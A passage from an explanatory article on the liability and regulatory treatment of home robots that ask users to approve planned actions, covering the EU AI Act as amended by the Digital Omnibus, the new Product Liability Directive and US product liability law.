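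Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI have changed when the duties for high-risk systems begin. The date for stand-alone systems is now 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), and the date for high-risk AI in regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The stand-alone list covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, but not clearing tables, so a home robot's AI would have to count as high-risk under the rules for regulated products. Under the Act as originally adopted, that meant the AI had to be a safety component of a product, or the product itself, and the product had to require assessment by an outside body. A network that stops the arm when a child approaches might qualify, but one that only decides which rack a glass goes in probably wouldn't.

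Accounts of the amendments differ on how they treat machinery. CMS lists it among the products with the August 2028 date. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 exempted AI in machinery from having to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The final law's full title, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), shows that it amends the Machinery Regulation. This is consistent with an exemption, but its scope is unclear from the title. A maker would be unwise to assume that Article 14 will apply directly or that it can be ignored.

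Even where Article 14 applies, it puts duties on the maker, not the householder. Deployers, such as companies that use high-risk AI, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but the Act doesn't count someone using AI for personal purposes as a deployer. So the Act may require a trained overseer for a cleaning company's robot but not for the same robot when a householder uses it.

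Providers of AI that generates synthetic video must mark the video as artificial in a machine-readable way, a duty that may already affect generated previews. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems that were on the market before 2 August. A generated preview of NEO emptying a jug would seem to fall under that rule. The mark helps software recognise the video as generated, but the owner can't use it to judge whether the prediction is accurate.

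### Who pays after the user has said yes

The new EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products, including software, put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data. It has no minimum for property damage, whereas the old directive excluded the first €500, so a broken €40 glass could in principle lead to a claim. It doesn't cover damage to the robot itself or to a laptop used only for work.

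A robot is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a user's approval of an action doesn't settle the question. According to the directive's recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes a user makes through lack of concentration. If a maker's own test shows that most households approve bad plans after a few weeks, the maker can hardly argue that a careless approval was unforeseeable.

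The approval matters more at the next stage. Under Article 13, a court may reduce the maker's liability, or reject it altogether, if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Suppose the owner of a €1,000 laptop read a clear warning, had an easy way to leave the jug where it was, and chose "Carry it anyway". If a court put 40% of the blame on the owner (an invented figure), the maker would pay €600. The case for a reduction would be much weaker if the preview was incomplete or the owner tapped out of habit.

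Only fault by the injured person, or by someone they are responsible for, can reduce what the maker owes. If the owner approves a plan and the robot ruins a guest's laptop, the owner is a third party, so the owner's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the guest. The same should apply to a child burned after a parent approves the plan. National law may let the maker recover part of what it pays from the owner afterwards. The maker can't exclude its liability under the directive by contract, so a button labelled "I accept the risk" wouldn't protect it.

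Records of approvals can help either side. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. That evidence could include the maker's own tests, which would support the user's case if they showed that people caught only 5% of faulty plans. Some companies may avoid testing for this reason, but that would be short-sighted, because a defect remains even if nobody measures it, and a maker without results can't show that its approval step worked.

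No court seems to have ruled on a home robot's approval step, so it is still unclear how judges will treat approval given out of habit. Under the directive's text, however, a user's approval reduces the maker's liability only in fairly narrow circumstances, and a third party's approval never reduces it.

### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14 that requires home robots to preview their actions or wait for approval. Intertek describes UL 3300 as a North American requirement for service robots, but it is a safety standard, not a statute. Retailers and insurers can still insist on certification. The Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies to tell the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard.

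In the United States, state law determines who pays for damage a robot causes. Many states consider a design defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable risk. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, rejects warnings as a substitute for a reasonably safe design. If keeping liquids away from electronics would have cost little, the maker can't rely on the robot having asked first. The user's approval can still count as fault, and most states then reduce the compensation by the user's share of the blame, though the rules for defective products vary. A laptop owner who was 40% to blame for a $1,000 loss might get $600 in one state and a different amount, or nothing, in another.
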